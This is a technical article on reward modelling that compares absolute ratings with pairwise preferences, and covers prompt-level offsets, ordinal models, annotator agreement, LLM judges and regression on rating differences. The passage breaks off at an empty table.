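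The Rasch model can separate ability from difficulty because each language model answers many prompts. A reward model scores responses, and each response belongs to a single prompt, so nothing separates its quality from the prompt's difficulty. A developer could assume that a language model has the same ability on every prompt. But if one language model had written all four responses in the running example, this assumption would attribute the entire difference between prompts A and B to difficulty. Subtracting the estimated difficulty would leave the two prompts with equal averages, the same result as using the language model's average score on each prompt as the reference.

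Replacing human raters with language models changes the standard again. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which such raters avoided the ends of the scale. If they pulled every rating halfway toward the middle, the ratings of A and B would change from 3, 2, 1 and 0 to 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1. The order would stay the same, but the gaps between ratings would be half as large, and a cutoff chosen for human ratings would keep a different share of responses.

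### Unequal steps and the top of the scale

Squared error treats the step from a rating of 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4. In the HelpSteer2 guidelines, a 0 is a useless response and a 1 is "still usable and helpful in a small way", while a 3 is mostly helpful and a 4 is extremely helpful. The ratings don't establish that these two steps are equally large.

The spacing between ratings can change which of two responses ranks higher. Suppose all raters give one response a 3, while half of them give another a 4 and the other half a 1. If the ratings are evenly spaced, the averages are 3 and 2.5, and the first response ranks higher. If a 4, meaning extremely helpful, is really worth 6 and the other ratings keep their values, the averages are 3 and 3.5, and the second ranks higher. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* warns that leaderboards that treat ordered categories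 as evenly spaced numbers can get the direction of an effect wrong, and that collecting more data does not correct this.

The scale also has a maximum, and coherence in HelpSteer2 averages 3.64 out of 4, which leaves little room to rate an exceptionally clear response above a clear one. Good responses can share a helpfulness rating too. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found that annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5 percent of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

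An ordinal model avoids the assumption of equal steps. It supposes that a rater perceives the quality of a response with some random noise and reports the category in which the perceived quality falls. The boundaries between categories, called cut-points, are parameters that training estimates. In the usual version, the ordered logit model, which Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, the probability of a rating of k or lower is

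P(z ≤ k) = σ(ζ_k − r(x,y)),

where ζ_k is the cut-point between k and k + 1. The average rating is then the sum of σ(r(x,y) − ζ_k) over all the cut-points.

Suppose the cut-points are 0, 1, 2 and 4, so that the top rating is hard to earn. Squared error would recover the averages in the bottom row:

| True quality | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 0.91 | 1.55 | 2.23 | 2.83 | 3.85 | 3.94 |

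A one-unit difference in quality changes the average rating by 0.60 to 0.68 points among the responses to A and B, but by only 0.09 points between qualities of 6 and 7. The ordinal model can recover the original spacing because it accounts for how often the responses with qualities of 6 and 7 get the top rating, which is 88 and 95 percent of the time. But telling such rates apart requires many ratings or pooling across similar responses.

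Adding the same constant to every score and cut-point changes no probability, so the ordinal model leaves one constant free for the whole dataset. The unit of the scores comes from the assumed noise, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If all prompts share the same cut-points, there is no separate free constant for each prompt. But if raters are more lenient on prompt B, they in effect lower their cut-points for B, and a model with shared cut-points will raise B's scores instead. Learning the cut-points relaxes the assumption about the steps of the scale, but the model still assumes that raters apply one standard across prompts.

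Afsharrad and colleagues apply the ordinal model to graded comparisons. Their annotators rate how much better one response is than another on a scale from −3 to 3, and the model applies the cut-points to the difference between the two scores. The grades add information about the gaps between responses to the same prompt, but they don't identify the prompt offset, because it cancels in the difference.

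In one of their experiments, learned cut-points compensated for preference labels that were shifted by one level. Average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, even when all the labels were shifted, compared with 0.84 for clean labels. A similar shift in single-response ratings would be harmless if it affected every prompt, but shared cut-points could not compensate for a shift that affected only some prompts.

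They also prove that when a model can place every training example in its labeled category, multiplying all scores and cut-points by a larger number always lowers the loss. No finite solution minimizes the loss in that case, so they add a penalty on the size of the cut-points. In a model of single-response ratings, this penalty would also set the remaining constant by convention, since it is smallest when the cut-points are centered on zero.

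### One reward from several ratings

A system that ranks or filters responses needs one number, so someone has to decide how much each attribute counts. To select training pairs and train a policy, the HelpSteer2 researchers used

0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence,

with weights that separated good from bad responses best on RewardBench. A response with top marks on all three attributes scores 7.6, so the result is no longer in rating points. Before reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues subtracted the average for the whole dataset and divided by its standard deviation. This sets a convenient overall zero and unit but preserves the differences between prompts.

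On RewardBench, the 70-billion-parameter model's score also included 0.55 times complexity and −0.4 times verbosity. The one-word reply "No" in the guidelines has top marks for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and zeros for complexity and verbosity, so it scores 7.6. An expert's answer to a legal question, with the same top marks, a 4 for complexity and a 2 for verbosity, would score 9.0. The legal answer scores higher because the question calls for more technical language, even though both replies have the highest possible ratings for helpfulness and correctness. RewardBench compares responses only within a prompt, so searching for the weights that perform best on it cannot detect this difference between prompts.

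Wang, Bukharin and colleagues trained one of their models on helpfulness alone. With this approach, developers don't have to choose weights for the attributes, because annotators combine the considerations themselves when they give an overall rating. In the original HelpSteer data, the other four attributes together explain 73 percent of the variance in helpfulness. But a single output doesn't show the reasons for a score, and developers can't change the weights later.

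ArmoRM learns its weights from preferences, and they depend on the prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues started from a Bradley–Terry reward model, kept its language model frozen and fitted only a linear layer with 19 outputs. They rescaled every rating to run from 0 to 1. This gives the scales the same endpoints but doesn't make the rating standards the same, since people rated HelpSteer and GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback, under different instructions. They therefore kept similar ratings, such as helpfulness from each dataset, as separate outputs.

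A second network then assigns each output i a weight g_i(x) based on the prompt. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. The final score is

R(x,y) = Σ g_i(x)·r_i(x,y),

and training adjusts the weights so that σ(β(R(x,y⁺) − R(x,y⁻))) matches people's choices, where β is one learned constant for all prompts. The idea is sensible, because safety should count for more on a dangerous request than on a mathematics problem. But it brings back a pairwise loss, and the weights affect the level of a prompt's scores as well as the gaps.

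Suppose a simplified version has only two outputs, helpfulness and safety, and β = 10. Two prompts each have a pair of completely safe responses that differ by 0.25 in helpfulness. People choose the more helpful response 88.1 percent of the time on the first prompt, which requires a helpfulness weight of 0.8, and 73.1 percent of the time on the second, which requires a weight of 0.4. Safety gets the rest of the weight in both cases. A completely safe response with a helpfulness of 0.5 then scores 0.6 on the first prompt and 0.8 on the second. The ratings are identical, so the second score is higher only because people's choices on that prompt were less consistent.

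ArmoRM has 19 outputs and a network that shares its parameters across prompts, so the effect there could be smaller or larger. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the internals of reward models, cautions against summarizing ArmoRM by a single direction in its hidden space, because the weights change with the prompt.

ArmoRM also corrects for verbosity before it applies the weights, by subtracting a multiple of the predicted verbosity rating from each output. The multiple is chosen so that the corrected output is uncorrelated with the predicted verbosity rating on UltraFeedback. This reduces the advantage of long answers, but a corrected output of 0.75 no longer means a rating three quarters of the way up the scale. A developer who needs an absolute cutoff would do better to apply it to the individual uncorrected outputs, which still estimate average ratings.

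### What sets the zero in other pointwise models

Models that judge mathematical solutions often learn from a yes-or-no criterion. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes training them with a cross-entropy loss on whether the final answer is correct. The score then estimates the probability that a solution is correct. A probability of one half, or log-odds of zero, means the solution is as likely to be right as wrong.

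Training on binary labels amounts to fitting an ordinal model with a single cut-point. If raters of A and B accepted responses with probability σ(q − 1.5), the four responses would have log-odds of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, which preserves the two-unit difference between the prompts. If responses are checked against a known correct answer, the criterion is also the same for every problem, so it depends much less on raters' standards than a helpfulness scale does. Weak checks can still introduce a prompt term. If a programming task has so few tests that half of all faulty programs pass, the model will learn to overestimate solutions to that task.

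Rubrics split a judgment into several criteria, and a language model often does the scoring. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) finds that such judges favor score options at particular positions in the list, some preferring the first and others the last. The order of the criteria also changes the scores. If all prompts share one rubric, some of this bias is the same for every prompt and shifts only the zero point of the scores. If each prompt has its own rubric, both the bias and the difficulty of the criteria can vary by prompt. A response that meets three of four demanding criteria gets the same 0.75 as one that meets three of four trivial ones. Averaging over a few random orders of the options reduces the position bias for most judges, but it doesn't correct for differences in how difficult the criteria are.

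*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) combines comparisons with a rating scale. Its reward model predicts a probability for each of a fixed set of ratings, and annotations of a response's quality level train the model to put more probability in the matching part of the scale. These annotations anchor the zero, because with comparisons alone, shifting both responses' probabilities up by one rating would leave the predicted preference unchanged, unless they ran into the end of the scale.

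Training with squared error gives a reward model a meaningful zero only if the labels have one. *BiasGRPO* (2026) trains a reward model for social bias with squared error, but its target scores come from a ranking algorithm applied to language models' choices of the best and worst items in small sets. The loss is pointwise, but the reward model still learns the algorithm's zero, which is a convention. If the sets don't connect all the items, each disconnected group has its own arbitrary zero.

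A reward model's scores can also lose their fixed zero point after training on ratings. NVIDIA combined regression on ratings with Bradley–Terry training in *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward*, and advises in the model card against comparing scores between prompts.

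## What do absolute ratings cost, and how reliable are they?

Published figures for absolute ratings and comparisons often come from different conditions, so the evidence for the usual objections to absolute ratings is weaker than it first looks. Those objections are that absolute ratings take longer to give than comparisons and that people give them less consistently.

### Rating and comparing the same responses

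In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues collected absolute ratings and preferences for the same pairs of responses. Three to five annotators worked independently on each pair. They first rated both responses on the five HelpSteer2 scales, then chose a preference from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) and justified it in writing. The preference scale had no zero, so that annotators would look for small differences instead of calling a tie. They could avoid choosing only by marking both responses as invalid.

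The project measures agreement with quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa,

κ = 1 − D_observed / D_chance,

where D_observed is the average squared difference between two annotators' labels for the same item, and D_chance is the average squared difference between labels drawn at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

| Stage | Helpfulness ratings | Preferences |
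|---|---|---|
| Before cleaning | 0.465 | 0.489 |
| After removing outliers and disputed tasks | 0.791 | 0.843 |
| After also removing near-ties | – | 0.878 |

Before cleaning, ratings and preferences were almost equally reliable. This comparison is rough because the 0.465 that Wang and colleagues report for ratings comes from early in the collection, before they clarified the guidelines. In the final figures, preferences look clearly more reliable, at 0.878 against 0.791 for ratings.

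The data cleaning favored preferences over absolute ratings in two ways. For both formats, the researchers kept the three closest labels for each task and dropped the task if those labels differed by more than two points. This rule was stricter for preferences, because two points is a third of their range (−3 to 3) but half the range of the absolute ratings (0 to 4). The researchers then dropped the 22 percent of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero.

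Removing near-ties can raise kappa even if annotators agree no better on the remaining pairs. D_chance is twice the variance of the labels. If D_observed is 1 and the variance is 2, kappa is 0.75. If dropping the middle of the scale raises the variance to 3 and D_observed stays the same, kappa rises to 0.83. The same arithmetic partly explains why coherence ratings reach a kappa of only 0.428 after cleaning. Most responses are coherent, so the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.65, compared with 1.27 for helpfulness. A disagreement of a given size therefore lowers kappa nearly four times as much for coherence as for helpfulness.

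High agreement also doesn't show that annotators hold all prompts to one standard, since they may all be lenient toward the same prompts.

### What each label leaves out

The difference between two responses' helpfulness ratings has a correlation of 0.90 with the preference between them. The two labels differ mainly in resolution. Annotators can record a preference too slight for a whole rating point, so they often prefer one of two equally rated responses. Conversely, in 7.4 percent of samples, the final preference was zero although the ratings differed by at least one point, probably because annotators disagreed and their preferences averaged out.

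Annotators slightly favored the second response, both when comparing the two responses and when rating each one individually. They preferred the second in 41.6 percent of tasks and the first in 36.5 percent. They gave the second a higher helpfulness rating in 39.3 percent of tasks and the first a higher rating in 33.9 percent. Stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may favor what they read last. If reading order is the cause, rating the responses individually did not remove its effect.

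Preferences don't record the overall level of quality, so annotators would probably choose "slightly better" for both A and B. The only absolute judgment the preference format allows is marking both responses as invalid, and the researchers excluded those labels from the final data.

### When different people rate and compare

The correlation of 0.90 is partly due to the procedure, since the same person rated two responses and then compared them in one sitting. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected ratings and comparisons separately, using 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. One group of 13 crowd workers rated single responses from 1 to 7, and another group of 13 chose the better response in each pair or called the two equal. Four workers labeled each item. GPT-3.5-Turbo also rated and compared responses on a larger set.

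Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into preferences and report that the formats disagree about 60 percent of the time. Most of that disagreement involves ties:

| Result for a pair | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Even when both formats produced a winner, the response people rated higher differed from the one they chose in about a third of cases.

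But people also disagree within a single format. Bansal and colleagues compared a fourth worker's choice with the majority choice of the other three and found 62.7 percent agreement, counting a case as half agreement if only one side said "equal". The same rule applied to the table above gives 63.1 percent agreement between people's ratings and their choices, so much of the inconsistency could be ordinary disagreement between workers. Format probably still has some effect, because the 63.1 percent figure compares two group verdicts, which should be steadier than one worker's choice. Noise is also a poorer explanation for GPT-3.5-Turbo's inconsistency, because the researchers ran the model at a setting that makes its answers nearly repeatable.

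Workers' explanations suggest how the format could affect their judgments. In one pair, workers who compared the responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Workers who rated each response on its own marked the dense one down for being dense and not following the instructions.

Seeing two responses together may also change the ratings. In 58 percent of 500 comparisons, the preference implied by side-by-side ratings differed from the one implied by separate ratings. A 3 in HelpSteer, where annotators rated responses independently, may therefore not mean quite the same as a 3 in HelpSteer2.

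### When comparing beats scoring

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, analyze the choice of format with two simple models. A person who scores an item of quality q_i reports

z = q_i + e,

where e is normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ_c. A person who compares two items chooses the first if

q_i − q_j + e′ > 0,

where e′ is normal noise with standard deviation σ. This is the Thurstone model, a close relative of the Bradley–Terry model.

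Shah and colleagues prove that if people judge d items with n labels spread evenly, the average squared error per item falls in proportion to d/n, whether the labels are scores or comparisons. Collecting more labels therefore doesn't favor scores, even though a comparison provides only a single bit. The better format depends on how noisy each one is and on the range of item quality, not on the number of items or labels.

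Their bounds are too loose to locate the break-even point. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the work, gives the constants. If qualities lie between −1 and 1 and σ is 1, the error from comparisons could be anywhere from about 0.00002 to 10,000 times d/n.

In a standard large-sample calculation for two responses to one prompt, n scores split evenly between the responses estimate the gap between them with variance 4σ_c²/n. If the responses are nearly equal, n comparisons estimate it with variance πσ²/(2n), or about 1.57σ²/n. Comparisons are therefore more precise when σ is less than about 1.6σ_c. The limit is lower for lopsided pairs, because when one response almost always wins, comparisons give little information about the size of the gap.

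| True gap | Better response wins | Comparing is better, for equal numbers of labels, if | Comparing is better, for equal numbers of responses read, if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 50% | σ < 1.60σ_c | σ < 1.13σ_c |
| σ | 84% | σ < 1.32σ_c | σ < 0.94σ_c |
| 2σ | 98% | σ < 0.72σ_c | σ < 0.51σ_c |

The last column applies when reading takes most of the time, since every comparison requires reading two responses. If people compared responses by scoring each one in their heads, with independent errors, σ would be 1.41σ_c. Comparing would then be better only in the first row, and only if labels cost the same regardless of how much there is to read.

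None of this applies to differences between prompts, because Shah and colleagues assume that comparisons connect all the items.

To measure the noise, the researchers ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They randomly assigned 100 workers per task either to give numbers or to compare items in pairs, then converted the numbers into comparisons.

| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
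|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their "error" rate is how often workers disagreed with each other. Comparing produced fewer errors in six of the seven tasks, so people do not seem to compare items by scoring each one first. The advantage was largest for circles and sounds. There was no clear difference for taglines, the task most like judging a language model's writing. The result for taglines is reversed in the 2014 version, with 29 percent for comparing and 31 percent for scoring.

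### What a label costs

Comparing looks almost twice as fast in the table because the times are for a whole task, and workers who compared items gave half as many answers, since they saw the same items in pairs. The counts in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) confirm this for search relevance, where 100 workers yielded 1,000 comparisons, either made directly or converted from scores. Each worker accounted for ten, covering 20 images. For search relevance, a comparison took 10.5 seconds and a score 9.3. For taglines, a comparison took about 50 seconds and a score 34. Comparing still saves time per item, because judging a pair took 44 to 73 percent as long as scoring both items.

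That saving is probably smaller for language model responses, which take longer to read. Responses in HelpSteer2 average nearly 1,500 characters, and an annotator has to read both responses in a pair whether rating or comparing them. Once they have been compared, rating them as well should add little to the cost.

Direct cost figures are scarce. Bansal and colleagues paid crowd workers $18 an hour and spent $1,000 on 4,000 ratings and 2,000 comparisons, an average of 17 cents per label. They do not give separate costs for the two formats.

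Quality control can matter more than the choice of format. HelpSteer2 contains 21,362 responses with three retained annotations each, or about 64,000 annotations. The project excluded roughly half of its annotations, so it must have collected about 128,000, or six for every response in the final dataset. Each annotation contained five ratings and went through at least two human reviews.

NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), contains no ratings. More than 6,400 annotators compared responses in 40,476 samples, again with three to five people per sample, and gave only a preference and a justification of one or two sentences. After similar filtering, kappa was 0.890. The main text gives no reason for dropping the ratings, but cost is a plausible one. Many of the tasks required annotators with a relevant degree, software engineering experience or fluency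 in a particular language, and the earlier protocol had asked for ten ratings before each preference.

HelpSteer3-Preference also shows that groups of annotators can use a scale differently. Annotators from one contractor handled general, scientific and coding tasks, and their preferences cluster around −2 and 2. Annotators from another handled multilingual tasks, and their preferences cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the contractors may have trained people to be more or less decisive, although easier multilingual prompts could also explain the pattern. A cautious group giving preferences understates the gaps between responses but can still pick the right winners, whereas a lenient group giving absolute ratings would distort the differences between prompts.

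### Raters with different scales

*Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) proves that raters' scores can carry useful information beyond their order even when the raters' scales are unknown, contrary to what many researchers have concluded. In the paper's model, rater j reports f_j(q) for an item of quality q, where f_j can be any increasing function. In the simplest case, two raters each score one of two items, assigned at random. Because neither rater scores both items, there are no rankings, and a method that uses only rankings has to guess which item is better.

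Suppose one rater reports quality exactly and another adds two points. One rates A's worse response, of quality 2, and the other rates B's better response, of quality 1. If the lenient rater gets A's response, the scores are 4 and 1, which correctly puts A's ahead, but if the lenient rater gets B's, they are 2 and 3, which wrongly puts B's ahead. If the raters are assigned at random, the higher score identifies the better response half the time, the same as guessing.

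But the misleading lead is smaller than the correct one. This is true for any two scales, because each rater would score the better item higher, so the better item's leads under the two assignments add up to a positive number. Wang and Shah use this fact in a randomized rule. If the scores differ by g, the rule picks the item with the higher score with probability

(1 + w(g))/2,

where w is any increasing function from 0 toward 1, such as g/(1 + g). In the example, the rule picks A's response with probability 0.875 under the first assignment and 0.25 under the second, for an average of 0.5625. They prove that such a rule beats guessing for any pair of scales, and that no rule without randomness can.

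A developer is unlikely to filter data by flipping a weighted coin, and the advantage over guessing can be tiny. Still, the result shows that ratings from people with unknown scales contain some information about differences between prompts, and that a large difference in ratings is better evidence than a small one.

The proof requires random assignment and a single scale per rater, so it doesn't cover a rater who is lenient only toward prompt B. Wang and Shah also exclude quick crowd work, where a person's scores may contradict their own rankings. They quote the program chair of a 2012 machine learning conference, who found that normalizing reviewers' scores to correct for their different scales was "significantly harmful".

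### Ratings by language models

Language models make both ratings and comparisons much cheaper. Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 ratings from GPT-3.5-Turbo and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, or about 0.6 and 1.3 cents each. Comparisons cost twice as much because the researchers ran each in both orders to cancel position bias. At these prices, rating five responses to a prompt costs about 3 cents, and comparing all ten pairs costs about 13 cents.

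GPT-3.5-Turbo rated most responses 5 or 6 out of 7 and gave fewer than 5 percent of them a 7, a score that people gave often. As a result, 57 percent of pairs had tied ratings, compared with 41 percent for people. Its ratings were still closer to the average of three workers' ratings than a fourth worker's were, with a mean difference of 0.90 points compared with 1.08. However, this measure makes raters who avoid the ends of the scale look more accurate than they are.

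Wang, Zeng and colleagues describe three drawbacks of using GPT-4 as the annotator, as UltraFeedback did. GPT-4 makes errors (it scores 86.0 percent on RewardBench), which limits the quality of the labels. It favors its own responses and those of models trained to respond similarly. OpenAI's terms can also restrict commercial use of the data. The favoritism is a particular problem for absolute ratings. If one prompt's responses come from models that imitate GPT-4 and another's do not, the first prompt's responses will be rated higher even if they are no better.

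In other respects, ratings have done better than comparisons in recent tests with language models as judges. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses and rewrote the one that a judge had ranked lower to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing its content. Across four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the rewrite reversed about 35 percent of pairwise verdicts but only 9 percent of those based on absolute scores.

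A coarse scale may explain some of this stability. When two responses followed all the formatting instructions equally well, the judges' absolute scores tied in 85 to 93 percent of cases, whereas direct comparison produced a tie in only 2 to 7 percent. Ties are correct there, but a judge that gives most responses the same score will also miss small real differences. Coarseness doesn't explain all of the stability, though. When one response broke an instruction and sounded assertive, the two larger judges still gave the compliant response a higher absolute score about as often as before, while their pairwise accuracy fell sharply.

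*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested how repeatable verdicts are by running each of 29 comparisons 50 times with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. The same judges' average scores for the two responses differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a 10-point scale. Yagubyan takes this as a sign that forced choices exaggerate weak differences. But both sets of responses averaged above 9, so the scores could instead be too compressed to show real differences. The small gaps are consistent with either explanation. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched responses, so verdicts on ordinary pairs are probably more stable.

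Repeating a judgment removes random variation but not a consistent bias toward assertive or flattering text. In Yagubyan's data, a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to reproduce the 50-trial verdict with 95 percent probability, so a stable comparison costs 11 times as much as a single one. Both studies used small or older judge models, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do better in either format.

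## On the same data, do ratings or comparisons train the better reward model?

Ratings and comparisons of the same responses train reward models of about equal accuracy, as long as the pairwise loss uses how strongly raters preferred one response. But accuracy here means ranking responses to a single prompt correctly, which is all most benchmarks measure. In the few tests that compare scores across prompts, models trained on ratings do modestly better.

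### Two kinds of label for the same responses

In October 2024, Wang and colleagues trained several reward models on HelpSteer2-Preference, all starting from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They trained some on the dataset's ratings with a squared-error loss and others on its preferences with a pairwise loss. They tested the models on RewardBench, then the standard benchmark, whose overall score averages pairwise accuracy over four categories.

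Each preference also has a strength, m, which runs from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better". The plain Bradley–Terry loss ignores this number. Two variants use it, where d is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's:

- Plain: −log σ(d)
- Margin: −log σ(d − m)
- Strength-weighted: −m · log σ(d)

The margin loss, from Meta's Llama 2 project, stays high until the gap is well above m. The weighted loss, which Wang and colleagues introduced, counts a pair with a strong preference three times.

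| Score gap d | Strength m | Plain loss | Margin loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 1 | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss is the same in the second and third rows, although the model ranks the pair correctly in one and incorrectly in the other. The weighted loss is lower for the correct ranking and rises fastest when the model badly misjudges a clear case.

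Both variants change the unit of reward. Suppose that raters prefer the better response to prompt A 73.1 percent of the time, and that their preference is always slight, whichever response they choose. The plain and weighted losses are lowest at a score gap of 1, the true difference in quality, while the margin loss is lowest at 1.65. If the raters who choose the better response call it "better" and the others call theirs "slightly better", the weighted loss is lowest at 1 + log 2 = 1.69, because its scores then reflect both how often raters prefer a response and how strongly.

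Neither variant sets the prompt offset, because both depend only on d.

### The RewardBench results

| Training | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on five attributes | 92.4 | 95.0 | 85.5 | 94.0 | 95.1 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
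| Strength-weighted | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Strength-weighted, starting from the helpfulness regression | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| The same, with extrapolation | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

Regression on helpfulness beats the plain pairwise loss by 1.5 points, but the weighted loss reduces the difference to 0.3. A score of 93 percent on 2,985 tasks has a sampling error of about half a point, so a difference of 0.3 is too small to favor either method. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little if the loss makes full use of them.

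The regression and pairwise models trained on slightly different data. The regression models trained on all the ratings twice. The pairwise models trained on 6,766 pairs, after the researchers removed disputed pairs and near-ties, and did so only once because a second pass led to overfitting. Regression took three times as much computing. For every model, the researchers picked the checkpoint with the best RewardBench score from a shortlist, which makes all the figures somewhat too high.

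The last row is the most exposed to this problem. Extrapolation moves the model's parameters further in the direction that the second stage of training moved them. Wang and colleagues tried nearly 30 step sizes on RewardBench itself and kept the best, so the final gain of 0.4 points may be partly luck.

The gain from training in two stages has better support. When the second stage used pairs derived from the ratings instead of the annotators' own preferences, the model scored 92.9, no better than the regression model it started from. Switching to a pairwise loss therefore did not help by itself, and the improvement to 93.7 with the annotators' preferences probably came from information that the ratings lacked. Training on preferences first and ratings second gave only 92.2. The pairwise model's scores ranged from about −35 to 5, so regression toward ratings of 0 to 4 started with very large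 errors.

Cleaning the labels mattered about as much as the choice of loss. Leaving in disputed pairs and averaging all annotations lowered the two-stage model's score from 93.7 to 92.3.

Preferences also did better than converted ratings when Wang and colleagues trained a policy directly with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts judged by GPT-4, the policy scored 52.8 with the annotators' preferences and 47.7 with pairs derived from ratings. The plain, margin and weighted versions of the DPO loss all scored between 52.6 and 52.9, so the advantage of the weighted loss did not carry over to DPO.

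The final model had also lost the zero point of the ratings, since a response that scored −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair.

### Ratings or differences between ratings

A developer who has ratings can still choose to train on the differences between them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, analyze when this improves the choice of a response. They assume that the true reward has the form

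r\*(x,y) = f\*(x,y) + b(x),

where f\* is a function that the reward model can represent and b(x) is any function of the prompt, such as the raters' leniency. Their measure of success is regret, the average reward lost by picking the response with the highest predicted score instead of the best one. Since b(x) never changes which response is best, they treat it purely as a nuisance. The theory therefore concerns only ranking within a prompt.

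Regression on ratings minimizes the average of (f(x,y) − z)², where z is the rating. Regression on differences minimizes the average of

[(f(x,y1) − f(x,y2)) − (z1 − z2)]²

over pairs of responses to the same prompt, so b(x) cancels. For two responses with prediction errors e1 and e2, the methods are related by

(e1² + e2²)/2 = ((e1 + e2)/2)² + ((e1 − e2)/2)².

The left side is the squared error of ordinary regression. The first term on the right is the error in the prompt's average score, and the second is the error in the gap. Regression on differences keeps only the second term.

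Suppose there are N_x prompts with N_a rated responses each, or N = N_x·N_a ratings in total, and that training picks the best of K candidate functions. Lee and colleagues bound the average squared error of the scores after subtracting each prompt's mean. With probability at least 1 − δ and up to constant factors, the error is at most

- Ratings: 2ε + [(F² + F·R)/N_x + σ²/N] · log(K/δ)
- Differences: [F²/N_x + (σ² + F·R)/N] · log(K/δ)

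Here F is the largest value that any candidate takes, R is the largest possible rating, σ² is the variance of the noise in the ratings, and ε is the smallest average squared error that any candidate can achieve. This error includes any part of b(x) that the candidates cannot represent, and more data does not reduce it. Differencing removes ε from the bound. It also divides F·R by the number of ratings instead of the number of prompts, so extra responses per prompt help more.

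A larger upper bound doesn't prove that a method does worse. Lee and colleagues therefore also construct a case in which regression on ratings makes poor choices, while regression on differences almost certainly makes none with enough prompts.

For reward models that are linear in d features, neither method always has the smaller bound:

- Ratings: ε + (other terms due to misfit) + σ²d/N + R²α₀²d/N²
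- Differences: σ²d_C/N + R²α_C²d_C/N²

d_C is the number of independent ways in which responses to the same prompt differ. The constants α₀ and α_C measure how unevenly the data cover the features and their within-prompt differences, respectively. If responses to a prompt rarely differ in some important feature, α_C can be far larger than α₀. When the model can represent the ratings fully, ε and the other misfit terms are zero, and regression on ratings also has the smaller leading term under a sharper bound.

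### Bias and variance with two prompts

The running example shows both sides of this tradeoff. The simple network computes r = w·q + c from quality q. If raters give both responses to B four extra points, the ratings are 3 and 2 for A and 5 and 4 for B. Across the four responses, higher quality now goes with lower ratings, so regression on ratings learns w = −0.6 and ranks the worse response first on both prompts. Its average squared error, which is ε here, is 0.8, and collecting more ratings of the same kind would not help. Regression on differences learns w = 1.

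If raters treat both prompts alike, regression on ratings is better. With n independent ratings of each response, the variance of the estimated w is σ²/(5n) from the ratings and σ²/n from their differences, so using differences would take five times as many ratings to reach the same precision. This is because most of the variation in quality lies between A and B, and differencing removes it.

In general, b extra points for B shift the weight that regression on ratings learns by −0.4b. Differencing then gives the more accurate estimate of w if

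b² > 5σ²/n.

With σ = 1, the leniency must exceed 2.2 points when each response has one rating, but only 0.22 points when each has 100. The more ratings there are, the less the variance matters and the more a small bias does. (A network that could recognize B's topic might learn the extra four points as a separate term and avoid the bias.)

Lee and colleagues confirm the pattern in a simulation with 200 prompts and eight responses to each. Each response is one of two types, and the better type depends on the prompt. Most sampled responses to a prompt are of one type, and the other appears with a set probability. The table shows the regret of regression on ratings minus that of regression on differences, so positive numbers mean that differencing did better. The size of b(x) is relative to a typical true reward of 1.

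| Probability of the rarer type | No b(x) | b(x) of size 0.5 | b(x) of size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
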